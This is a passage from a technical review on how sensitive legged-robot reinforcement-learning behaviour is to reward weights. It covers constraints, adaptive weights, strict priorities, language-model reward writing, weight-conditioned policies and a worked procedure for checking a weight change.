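δ = max over i of p_i × min(v_i / v_i^max, 1)

Here v_i is the size of the violation, v_i^max tracks the largest recent violation, and p_i is the highest probability allowed for constraint i. The simulated robot keeps moving but receives only a fraction 1 − δ of its present and future rewards.

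This removes the need to match a penalty's scale to the reward's scale, because multiplying every reward weight by ten also multiplies the future reward the robot would lose by ten. The rewards have to be positive or zero, since cutting off negative future rewards would increase the robot's total reward.

Even small values of p_i can sharply reduce the return. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a δ of 0.05 at every step cuts the return from 100 to about 16, and a δ of 0.25 cuts it to about 3. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for dangerous events, such as the body hitting the ground. For most other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

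They trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 on flat ground with four seeds per method. CaT scored 682.9 on the tracking reward, with a spread of 5.8, and exceeded the torque limit of 3 newton-metres 0.5% of the time. Their version of P3O, an earlier constraint method, scored 593.2, with a spread of 49.5, and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When they set p_i to 1 for all constraints, the robot learned nothing and scored zero, probably because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of the more than 60 constraints and so never received any reward to learn from. p_i therefore also has a range that prevents learning, but they tested no values between 0.25 and 1, so it is unclear where that range begins.

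CaT can also replace the speed-tracking reward with a constraint that keeps the speed within 0.2 m/s of the command. Chane-Sane and colleagues compared the two versions on the real robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Each figure covers four policies with ten attempts per obstacle.

| Version | Success rate | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
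| Speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Speed as a reward, style constraints always on | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Most of the gain from making speed a constraint came when the robot climbed stairs sideways, where success rose from 42.5% to 85%. But the robot also spent more time over the torque limit. Turning all the objectives into constraints does not remove the trade-off between them, which here shifted towards speed.

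The last row shows what happens when constraints conflict. One style constraint limits body tilt to 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. This is sensible on flat ground, but the robot has to tilt to climb a platform. CaT normally turns the style constraints off when the ground ahead is uneven, and leaving them on cut success on the platform from 77.5% to 17.5%. It also increased the time spent over the torque limit, even though the style constraints do not cover torque. The switch depends on another number, the height variation at which the software stops treating the ground as flat.

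### Weights that respond to danger

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, adjust the weights from moment to moment with a method called ROGER. The reward has a task part R₀ and penalties R_i:

R = λ₀R₀ − Σ λ_i R_i

The engineer gives each penalty a threshold τ_i. The software then estimates each penalty from recent data, with a margin of three standard deviations, and calculates

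Δ = min(Σ (R_i/τ_i)², 1)

λ₀ = 1 − Δ

λ_i = Δ × (R_i/τ_i)² / Σ (R_j/τ_j)²

In the main experiment, the task was to walk forward quickly and the penalties were roll (tilting sideways) and pitch (tilting forwards or backwards), each with a threshold of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If the estimates are 0.1 for roll and 0.05 for pitch, Δ is 0.31. Speed then gets a weight of 0.69, roll 0.25 and pitch 0.06. If either angle reaches 0.2, speed gets no weight. The same happens when both reach 0.15, because their squared ratios to the threshold add up to more than 1.

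The tests used a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg quadruped, with at least ten repetitions per method and 500 short episodes in each. The fixed penalty was the best one found in a grid search. CRPO, an earlier method, ignores the task reward whenever a penalty exceeds a tolerance.

| Method | Final speed (m/s) | Steps over the tilt limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | about 0.3 | 3 in 25,000 |
| CRPO | about 0.3 | 0 in 25,000 |
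| ROGER | 0.6 | 1 in 50,000 |

A well-chosen fixed penalty also met the constraints. If ROGER and the fixed penalty had the same true violation rate, the fixed penalty would have at least three of the four violations by chance about 11% of the time, so the counts do not show that ROGER is safer.

ROGER's clear improvement was in speed. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong call the gain 50%, but 0.6 m/s is double 0.3 m/s. Training on speed alone also gave about 0.6 m/s, but with tilts of more than 30 degrees, so ROGER prevented the tilting with no visible loss of speed. It also avoided the grid search, though the published comparison doesn't rule out that a finer search would have found a fixed penalty that gave both speed and safety.

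In the same experiment, the Lagrangian method let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong suggest that multipliers which start near zero take several updates to become large enough. During those updates the robot can tip over, which matters far more on a real machine than in simulation.

They then trained a physical B1 from scratch. In all five trials it learned to walk without falling, each within about an hour, and it reached 0.3 m/s after 250 episodes with both angles inside the limits. With only five trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The controller also helped, because it produces rhythmic leg movements by design, keeps the hips from moving sideways, and varies its parameters once per episode instead of adding noise at every step. The hardware trials used only ROGER, so they do not show how a fixed penalty would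 have performed.

The theory behind ROGER assumes that the best behaviour has penalties near zero and that a small change in the policy doesn't cause a sudden change in motion. A one-legged hopper breaks both assumptions, because it needs torque to hop and falls easily. Over at least 20 simulated trials, ROGER moved the hopper about as far as CRPO did, with 58% less torque and 53% less tilt, but it did not prevent falls. With both thresholds halved, the hopper first reduced its penalties and only later learned to move forward.

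### Strict priorities

In a weighted sum, enough of a minor benefit can always outweigh a major harm. A strict, or lexicographic, order prevents this by letting the second objective matter only where it does not worsen the first. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) applies this idea to policies that are already trained. The method edits the paths the policy's network proposes while the robot is in use and leaves the network unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about reward weights in training.

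Suppose the first priority is to avoid obstacles, with cost g, and the second is to follow a preferred route, with cost f. A weighted method moves the path in the direction that lowers f + wg. Jia and How instead use a multiplier that they recalculate at every edit:

λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|², 0)

The gradients ∇f and ∇g give the directions in which the preference cost f and the collision cost g rise, and φ is the rate at which the edit should reduce g. If ∇f·∇g is −2, |∇g|² is 4 and φ is zero, then λ is 0.5, which is just enough to stop the collision cost from rising. If ∇f is scaled up by a factor of four, λ becomes 2. A fixed weight of 1 would be larger than necessary in the first case and too small in the second.

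They compared the two methods on a simulated arm that has to move a rod between six posts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded as they increased the step size, which controls how far each edit moves the path.

| Method | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 73.3 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
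| Fixed weight 10 | 89.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 |

The best fixed weight depends on the step size. A weight of 1 is best at the smallest step size, but at the largest it succeeds only 55.6% of the time, and a weight of 0.1 does much better. Jia and How kept the strict method's setting the same throughout, and it always did at least as well as the best fixed weight. But doubling the step size from 16 to 32 still reduced the strict method's successes by a quarter and left it less than two points ahead of a fixed weight of 0.1.

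At the smallest step size, a tenfold error in the fixed weight in either direction lowered performance by at most 11 percentage points, so the weighted sum was not especially brittle there either. It was much more brittle in another of their examples, where a simulated path had to avoid walls first and lawns second. With a wall weight of 30 and a lawn weight of 3, no path entered a wall. Raising the lawn weight to 10 sent 189 of 200 paths into one. This is a clear case of brittleness, though in a simple two-dimensional world with no robot dynamics.

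The benefit of a strict order depends on how much the costs vary between tasks. Jia and How simulated a delivery robot that had to avoid high kerbs first and lawns second. A long route can cross much more lawn than a short one, so no single weight suits every delivery. Over 60 deliveries, averaged across three repeats, the strict method succeeded 56 times and drove 2.6 m on lawns per trip. The tuned weighted sums succeeded 50 to 51 times and drove at least 6.3 m on lawns per trip. The strict method's routes were about 9 m longer. On household tasks for a robot arm, where the costs varied less, a tuned weighted sum did just as well.

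A strict order needs tolerances, because otherwise a meaningless difference in the first objective would override every objective below it. The delivery robot keeps every proposed path whose kerb cost is within 0.1 of the lowest. It therefore keeps a path that is 0.09 worse but drops one that is 0.11 worse, however much lawn the dropped path would have avoided. The engineer also has to mean the order literally, and few people would want a robot to take any detour, however long, to avoid a few centimetres of grass.

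### Copying a reference motion

An engineer who knows what the gait should look like can reward the robot for matching a reference motion. Jeon and colleagues list several sources of reference motions in earlier work, including motion capture of dogs, clinical data on human walking, and planned movements of a simplified robot.

The gait example shows why this makes the other weights less critical. Suppose the robot earns an extra 0.5 per step for matching a recorded trot and nothing extra for other gaits. The trot's score rises from 1.4 − 7w to 1.9 − 7w, where w is the energy weight. The trot never scored highest before, but now it does for every w from 0.033 to 0.27, so the energy weight can vary by a factor of eight and the robot will still trot. The matching weight still has to be large enough, because the trot would never score highest with an extra reward below 0.1.

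The robot then trots whether or not a trot is the right choice. Kim and colleagues point out that this approach limits the robot to motions similar to the available demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues warn that the policy may learn to copy the reference at the expense of the task if the reference or weight is poorly chosen. A robot that matches a flat-ground recording too closely would struggle with a high platform, as Solo-12 did when its style constraints stayed on.

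Kim and colleagues' constraint prescribes only the timing of the footsteps, which leaves more freedom. They retrained a robot to bound instead of trot by changing only the timing pattern, and the new gait worked on hardware.

### Are limits easier to set than weights?

Papers on constraints and on ROGER argue that an engineer can choose a limit in physical units more easily than a weight. This is clearly true of hardware limits. Kim and colleagues' software reads the maximum torque and speed of each joint from the robot's description file, so engineers don't need a sweep to find them.

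Other limits in the same study are harder to interpret. The limit on unwanted body motion, 0.35, applies to an average of one vertical speed and two rotation rates, so it has no single physical unit. Kim and colleagues set this limit by looking at training logs, much as they might have tuned a weight.

Even a limit with a clear unit can allow more frequent violations than it seems to. The joint constraints permit a violation score of 0.025, and each of the 12 joints contributes one-twelfth when it is out of range. One knee could therefore exceed its torque limit 30% of the time and still satisfy the constraint. In 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's torque score was 0.002, far below the permitted 0.025.

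Kim and colleagues also compared how much tuning each method needed. They started with a simple walking reward and tried to prevent body contact, reduce slipping and produce a trot. They needed nine rounds of tuning with penalties and three with constraints. But they wrote the scenario themselves, and they began each penalty search far from a useful value. For example, the weight on body contact went from 1 to 100 to 10,000. Two of the three constraint limits were 0.025, a value they also used in their main experiments. A fairer test would have several engineers try both methods on a robot that none of them had tuned before.

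Limits do not remove jumps in behaviour. If the rule is to use the fastest gait with an energy of at most 7, the robot trots at 1.4 m/s. Lowering the limit to 6.9 makes it walk at 1 m/s, so a 1.4% change in the limit cuts the speed by 29%, and the logarithmic version of B is about 23. But the engineer knows in advance that the energy will not exceed 6.9. A weight gives no such assurance about any quantity, even when behaviour changes smoothly.

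Unlike weights, a set of limits can also be impossible to meet. In the example, no gait reaches 1.5 m/s with an energy of 7. The method determines what the engineer sees when this happens.

| Method | What happens when the limits conflict |
|---|---|
| Lagrangian | At least one multiplier keeps growing and drowns out the task reward |
| Barrier with adjustable limits | Training finishes, but the robot exceeds a limit |
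| CaT | The robot loses much of its reward at every step and may learn nothing |
| Strict priorities | The robot gives up the lower priority first |

Training can also end with a limit still exceeded. A logarithmic barrier can't start from a policy that breaks a limit, so Kim and colleagues temporarily widen each limit to just above the policy's current cost and tighten it as the policy improves. If the policy stops improving, the widened limit stays in force. When they increased either of two barrier settings tenfold, the score for unwanted body motion ended at about 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. The training reward would not have revealed this, so the engineer has to compare each final cost with the original limit.

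## Tuning a robot's objective and checking it before the robot moves

Constraints and priorities leave an engineer with fewer weights to choose, but the engineer still usually chooses them by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert users of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

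Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who trains legged robots, calls reward tuning "an art and not a science" in a webinar for the robot maker Humanoid. He found his current rewards through practice, and he warns that some changes matter far more than they seem to, such as whether a tracking reward squares the error. The squared version, exp(−e²), is nearly flat at its peak, so correcting an error of 0.02 gains only 0.0004. The unsquared version, exp(−|e|), has a sharp peak, so the same correction gains about 0.02. It therefore rewards continual tiny corrections, which can make the robot jitter. His warning comes from experience rather than measurement, but the arithmetic supports it.

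### How experts misjudge a reward

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people, mostly doctoral students, to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The reward is set by four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose these numbers, an algorithm and its hyperparameters.

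Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward to separate faults in the reward from faults in training. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants wrote a reward that was wrong for at least one layout.

One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. This ranking is sensible, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches it without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for about ten steps (10), and walks back hungry and thirsty (−9). The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while drinking continuously earns 0.3 per step.

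Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking the states from best to worst, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A robot engineer makes the same mistake by setting a per-step penalty that looks small but adds up enough over an episode to make falling worthwhile.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. They trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 (68%) had dropped a reward that beat their final choice by a set margin under at least one algorithm.

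The margin was only about four steps per 200-step episode. Participants tried about four rewards each, which gave a typical participant around nine chances to exceed it, so some of the 68% could be due to chance. Other gaps are too large for chance to explain. One participant's earlier reward scored 138,092 and the final one scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The final numbers were −5, 15, 5 and 100, and the earlier ones were −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1. The proportions are similar, so the roughly hundredfold change in scale probably caused most of the drop.

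In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical order). Each score averaged only ten runs, and noise pushes the correlation towards zero. But over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on one reward did about seven times as well at 0.8 as at 0.99. An engineer who changes the discount factor should therefore expect to retune the reward weights.

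### Automated search

Software can search for reward weights if the engineer supplies a separate task score, such as distance travelled without a fall. Dierkes and colleagues used such a score to search for weights and hyperparameters together. Booth and colleagues' results also support a joint search.

An automated search finds good reward weights faster than a person would, but it doesn't make them less brittle and can even favour brittle ones. Suppose one value of a weight scores 100 but only 40 when it is raised or lowered by 10%, while another scores 90 and drops only to 88 after the same changes. An ordinary search picks the first. If the search instead averaged each value's score with those of its two neighbours, the first would get 60 and the second about 89. This would triple the number of training runs, and it is a suggestion based on the arithmetic that has not been tested.

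### Language models that write rewards

Eureka, which NVIDIA researchers presented in 2023, uses a language model to write the whole reward function as code. Given a task description and the simulator's code, the model proposes several rewards. Eureka trains a policy on each one and evaluates the policy with a separate task score. The model then receives the scores and a record of how each reward term changed during training, and it writes a new batch. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but notes that Eureka needs many full training runs.

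*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can't define good performance itself, so somebody still has to supply the task score that guides its search.

The task score may also omit what matters on a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors, so the search favours rewards without safety terms. They added an instruction to include terms for stability and smoothness. A language model then also chose the ranges of randomised physics. They tested the results on a Unitree Go1, which had to run at 2 m/s along a five-metre track.

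| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 |
| Eureka | None | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 ± 0.25 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, which determined whether the robot moved at all. The first and fourth rows use the same randomisation, and the robot was about as fast with the language model's reward as with the human one. Most of DrEureka's speed advantage over the human design therefore seems to come from its choice of randomised physics.

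Newer systems keep Eureka's loop but use stronger models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a version with GPT-6 Astra in the Isaac Lab simulator as a baseline for its own method. The search has two rounds of two candidate rewards each. If four equally good rewards were each trained once, the best would score about one standard deviation above the average by luck alone. The AI agent also builds the evaluator that scores the policies, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the reward and the evaluator.

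Automatic judges add errors of their own. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 image-based judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If both are 77% and 10 of 100 attempts fail, the judge accepts about two of the failures and rejects about 21 of the 90 successes. The survey also illustrates that computing time can be a heavier burden than language-model fees. A run of Eurekaverse, a related system that writes training environments, costs about 15 dollars in fees but takes 24 hours on eight graphics cards.

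Language models therefore help an engineer find a working reward faster. The loop returns the candidate with the best score but doesn't show what happens when one of that candidate's weights is 10% higher, so the engineer has to test that separately.

### Stated weights as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't take the engineer's weights literally. It treats them as evidence about the weights the engineer really wants:

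P(true weights | stated weights) ∝ P(stated weights | true weights) × P(true weights)

The first factor on the right is high when the behaviour that the stated weights produce in training would also score well under the true weights.

In the earlier example with three gaits, the reward is speed minus w times energy, and running is best on flat ground for any w below 1/6. An engineer who sets w to 0.10, watches the robot run and is satisfied has learned only that the true weight is probably below 1/6.

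Now the robot reaches soft sand, where running uses 14 units of energy per step and walking uses 5. A robot that treats the stated weight as exact runs on sand at w = 0.10 and walks at w = 0.12, because the better gait changes at w = 1/9. The engineer could not have noticed this on flat ground, where both weights give the same gait. A robot using inverse reward design infers from either weight that the true weight lies between 0 and 1/6. If it is cautious, it then chooses the gait with the best worst case in that range. Running could score as low as −0.33 and walking no lower than 0.17, so it walks whichever weight the engineer wrote.

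This reduces brittleness, at least for changes in the weight that make no difference in training. A stated weight just above 1/6 would still lead to a different conclusion, because the robot would then walk on flat ground too. The method also requires predictions of how the robot would behave under many possible weights, and training a separate legged-robot policy for each would take a lot of computation.

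Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because far more of their participants' rewards were right for the easy layout than for the hard one. They also mention a tool by He and Dragan (2021) that finds situations where a reward leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

A policy can also learn to act well for a whole range of weights. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a random set of weights, gives it to the policy as an extra input, and uses it to score the episode. The critic predicts the return from each reward term separately, and PPO combines the resulting advantages with the weights drawn:

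A = Σ w_i A_i

After training, the engineer can change a weight and see the new behaviour immediately.

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a two-legged robot with 20 joints that copies recorded human motions. The policy has seven reward weights, six for matching parts of the recorded motion and one for smoothness. Training took about five days on one graphics card.

The researchers first had the robot dance on the spot with all weights equal. Its joints jittered much more than in simulation. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter and brought the real motion closer to the simulated one. They then tuned the weights for a double pirouette, which they describe as beyond the abilities of an earlier controller with fixed weights. No single set of weights was enough, because the robot needed a high velocity weight at the start to build up rotation and a higher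 smoothness weight at the end. Finding these settings took about a day on the robot, whereas retraining would have taken five days per attempt.

A policy trained with PPO for one fixed set of weights learned faster and reached a somewhat higher reward than this more flexible approach. The hardware results are demonstrations of two motions, so they give no failure rate.

In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a Unitree Go2 with three weights that add up to 1, for following commands, stability and efficiency. On the real robot, they compared equal weights with settings that gave 0.8 to one goal and 0.1 to each of the others. The table gives averages over five trials in which the robot followed the same recorded commands.

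| Setting | Energy (J/m) | Position error (m) | Peak tilt (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 124.6 | 0.534 | 0.196 |
| Mostly tracking | 169.6 | 0.405 | 0.281 |
| Mostly stability | 132.4 | 0.538 | 0.158 |
| Mostly efficiency | 102.3 | 0.624 | 0.187 |

Each setting improved the quantity it favoured, including at faster and slower speeds. Moving from equal weights to mostly efficiency raised the efficiency weight eightfold relative to the other two, but energy use fell by only 18%. The logarithmic version of the brittleness measure B is therefore about −0.09, and it was between −0.06 and −0.17 in all three speed ranges. Four widely spaced settings could miss a sudden change between them, but Mousa and colleagues also tested 100 settings in simulation, where each goal's score rose fairly steadily with its weight. On average, 7.5% of simulated robots fell, mostly near the extreme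 settings.

One hardware result does not fit this pattern. At slow speeds, with weights that mostly favoured stability, the robot's velocity error was 2.2 m/s, compared with 0.33 m/s for equal weights. Its peak tilt was slightly lower, so an engineer who checked only tilt would have missed the error. Because its position error barely changed, the velocity error probably came from brief bursts or from the motion-capture system.

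*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) uses smaller steps. It trains a humanoid policy to balance following commands against giving way when pushed, and tests the command weight from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. In the middle of the range, each step changes the weight by about 10%. The trade-off changed smoothly with the weight, and the robot never fell. Each trial lasted five seconds, and the plotted errors are smoothed, which could blur a small jump.

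Conditioned policies, which take reward weights as inputs, are less brittle to changes in those weights. Separate training runs at two nearby weights can settle on different gaits by chance. A conditioned policy uses one network for both, and that network's output usually changes gradually with its inputs. Its smooth response is therefore poor evidence about ordinary retraining, which would produce a separate network for each weight.

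The remaining weights are as brittle as before. Mousa and colleagues kept the terms for foot contact and posture fixed, and the robot fell in 6% of difficult simulated tests. With other designs, such as removing these terms or making them a fourth adjustable goal, it fell in as many as 21.8%.

A change of weights can also trigger the wrong response from other parts of the training software. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a robot to balance speed against keeping its load in place. The usual terrain curriculum moves robots to easier ground if they do not travel far enough, so it treats a robot that walks carefully because its weights favour the load as if it were failing to learn. The same could happen in an ordinary weight sweep when a higher energy penalty slows the robot. The engineer should therefore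 record the terrain level each run reached.

### Failures on real robots

The clearest case of dangerous motion in this work came from the ranges of randomised physics rather than the reward. Ma and colleagues kept DrEureka's reward fixed and had the language model choose these ranges without knowing which were workable. They tried two versions of this, with 16 policies each. In both, 15 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors.

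Eureka's original reward had a milder result, since the robot failed to walk. That reward was an entirely different program from DrEureka's, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a small change in a weight.

AMOR gives the most direct evidence of how a reward weight affects behaviour on hardware. The robot and the policy network stayed the same while the smoothness weight changed, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the reduction in jitter. Jitter matters for safety because it heats motors and wears gears. The jitter also shows why a smoothness weight that works in simulation may be too low for a real robot.

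Morgenstein suggests that a reward weight may also explain what he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome", in which a humanoid takes many small, hesitant steps. The penalty for falling is usually the largest in the reward, so the policy learns to prioritise staying upright above everything else. He attributes most failures on hardware, though, to poor measurements of the robot's physical properties.

### Checking a weight change

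This procedure is for an engineer who wants to change one reward weight on a robot that already works. Some steps are based on experiments and others on engineering judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Choose behaviour metrics and limits before training | Evidence: total reward is not comparable across weights |
| Retrain at the new weight and at 10–25% either side, with several seeds each | Evidence for several seeds; judgement for the range |
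| Reject the weight if its neighbours behave differently | Judgement, supported by the theory of jumps |
| Watch the motions as well as comparing scores | Evidence: similar scores can hide different gaits |
| Test pushes, friction and delay in simulation | Some evidence for the method; judgement for the pass marks |
| Use torque limits, a tether and a fallback controller on the robot | Mostly judgement and common practice |

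Training at neighbouring weights tests the training recipe rather than the policy that will run on the robot, because the weight has no further effect on an ordinary policy once training has finished. But if policies trained with a weight 15% higher or lower behave differently, two behaviours may score almost equally well at the chosen weight. Retraining, perhaps after a software update or a change of battery, could then produce the other behaviour. A range of 10–25% covers the adjustments engineers commonly make, but no experiment has established it as the right range.

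All the runs need enough training time. Morgenstein advises training for two to five times as long as seems necessary from the reward curve, because the small penalties keep smoothing the motion after the total reward levels off. If he is right, stopping early could hide the effect of changing one of those penalties.

For the simulated stress tests, the engineer can borrow a step from DrEureka. Ma and colleagues tested a trained policy by changing one physical property at a time and recording the range over which the robot still succeeded. They used these ranges to plan further training. An engineer could instead compare the old and new policies, and treat a narrower range of workable friction in the new policy as a warning. Changing one property at a time can miss dangerous combinations, such as a slippery floor with delayed motor commands, so the test should also include some combinations.

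Torque limits should be set in the simulator before retraining begins, because a policy trained with stronger motors than the robot has may rely on them. For the controller that turns joint targets into torques, Morgenstein's rule of thumb is to set the stiffness so that an error as large as the joint's full range produces the maximum torque. A joint with a limit of 24 newton-metres and a range of 2 radians would get a stiffness of 12 newton-metres per radian. He then divides the stiffness by about 20 to get the damping, here 0.6.

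A tether matters because cutting the power makes a legged robot collapse. When Ma and colleagues taught a quadruped to balance on a yoga ball, they loosely strapped it to a person at the centre of the room. A fallback controller should take over when tilt or joint speed passes a set limit. It should be one the engineer has already tested, such as a routine that lowers the robot to the ground.

### A worked example

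All the numbers in this example are invented. In simulation, a quadruped trained with an energy weight of 1.0 trots at 1.5 m/s and uses 190 joules per metre. The engineer wants to reduce this to 185 and proposes a weight of 1.2. Before training, the engineer sets three more requirements: every run must trot, the speed error must not exceed 0.15 m/s, and the feet must rise at least 4.5 cm. The engineer also tests two neighbours, 1.0 and 1.4, each about 17% away from the proposed weight. The table gives the results of ten runs at each weight, with averages over the runs that trot.

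| Energy weight | Runs that trot | Energy (J/m) | Speed error (m/s) | Foot height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 190 | 0.08 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 10 of 10 | 172 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| 1.4 | 6 of 10 | 160 | 0.13 | 4.6 |

The new weight, 1.2, meets every requirement, and all ten robots trot. At 1.4, only six trot and the other four stand still. This difference has a p-value of about 9%, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The engineer rejects 1.2 anyway, because a bad weight could destroy a robot, while rejecting a good one would only waste a few hours of training.

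The engineer then tries 1.1, with neighbours at 0.95 and 1.25. All 30 robots trot, using 194, 181 and 168 joules per metre as the weight rises. B is about −0.5 on both sides of 1.1, so energy use changes gradually. If the chance of standing still is the same at all three weights, 30 runs without a failure put it below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The engineer has now used 60 runs, which take about 30 hours at half an hour each.

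The videos show that two of the ten robots trained at 1.1 drag a hind foot when they turn left, a problem that was not visible in the averages. The engineer adds hind-foot height in turns to the list of metrics and selects one of the other eight policies for the stress tests. The table gives the number of falls in 1,000 simulated trials, for which the engineer has set a limit of 50.

| Condition | Old policy | New policy |
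|---|---|---|
| Sideways push | 4 | 6 |
| Slippery floor | 10 | 14 |
| Motor commands delayed by 30 ms | 8 | 11 |
| All three together | 25 | 140 |

The new policy passes each test alone but fails when the tests are combined, perhaps because its lower steps leave less room for recovery. The engineer adds random delays to the training. Because randomised physics is part of the objective, sheHas to retrain at all three weights and repeat the checks. This time the robots trot in every run. The new policy falls 38 times in the combined test and uses 183 joules per metre.

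On the real robot, the engineer starts with a loose tether and low speed, and alternates between the old and new policies on the same floor. The old policy uses 205 joules per metre and the new one uses 197. The saving is about 4%, as in simulation, but the robot still misses the target of 185. Reducing energy use further would require a higher weight, closer to the point where some robots stop moving, so the engineer keeps the weight at 1.1 and looks for the remaining savings elsewhere.
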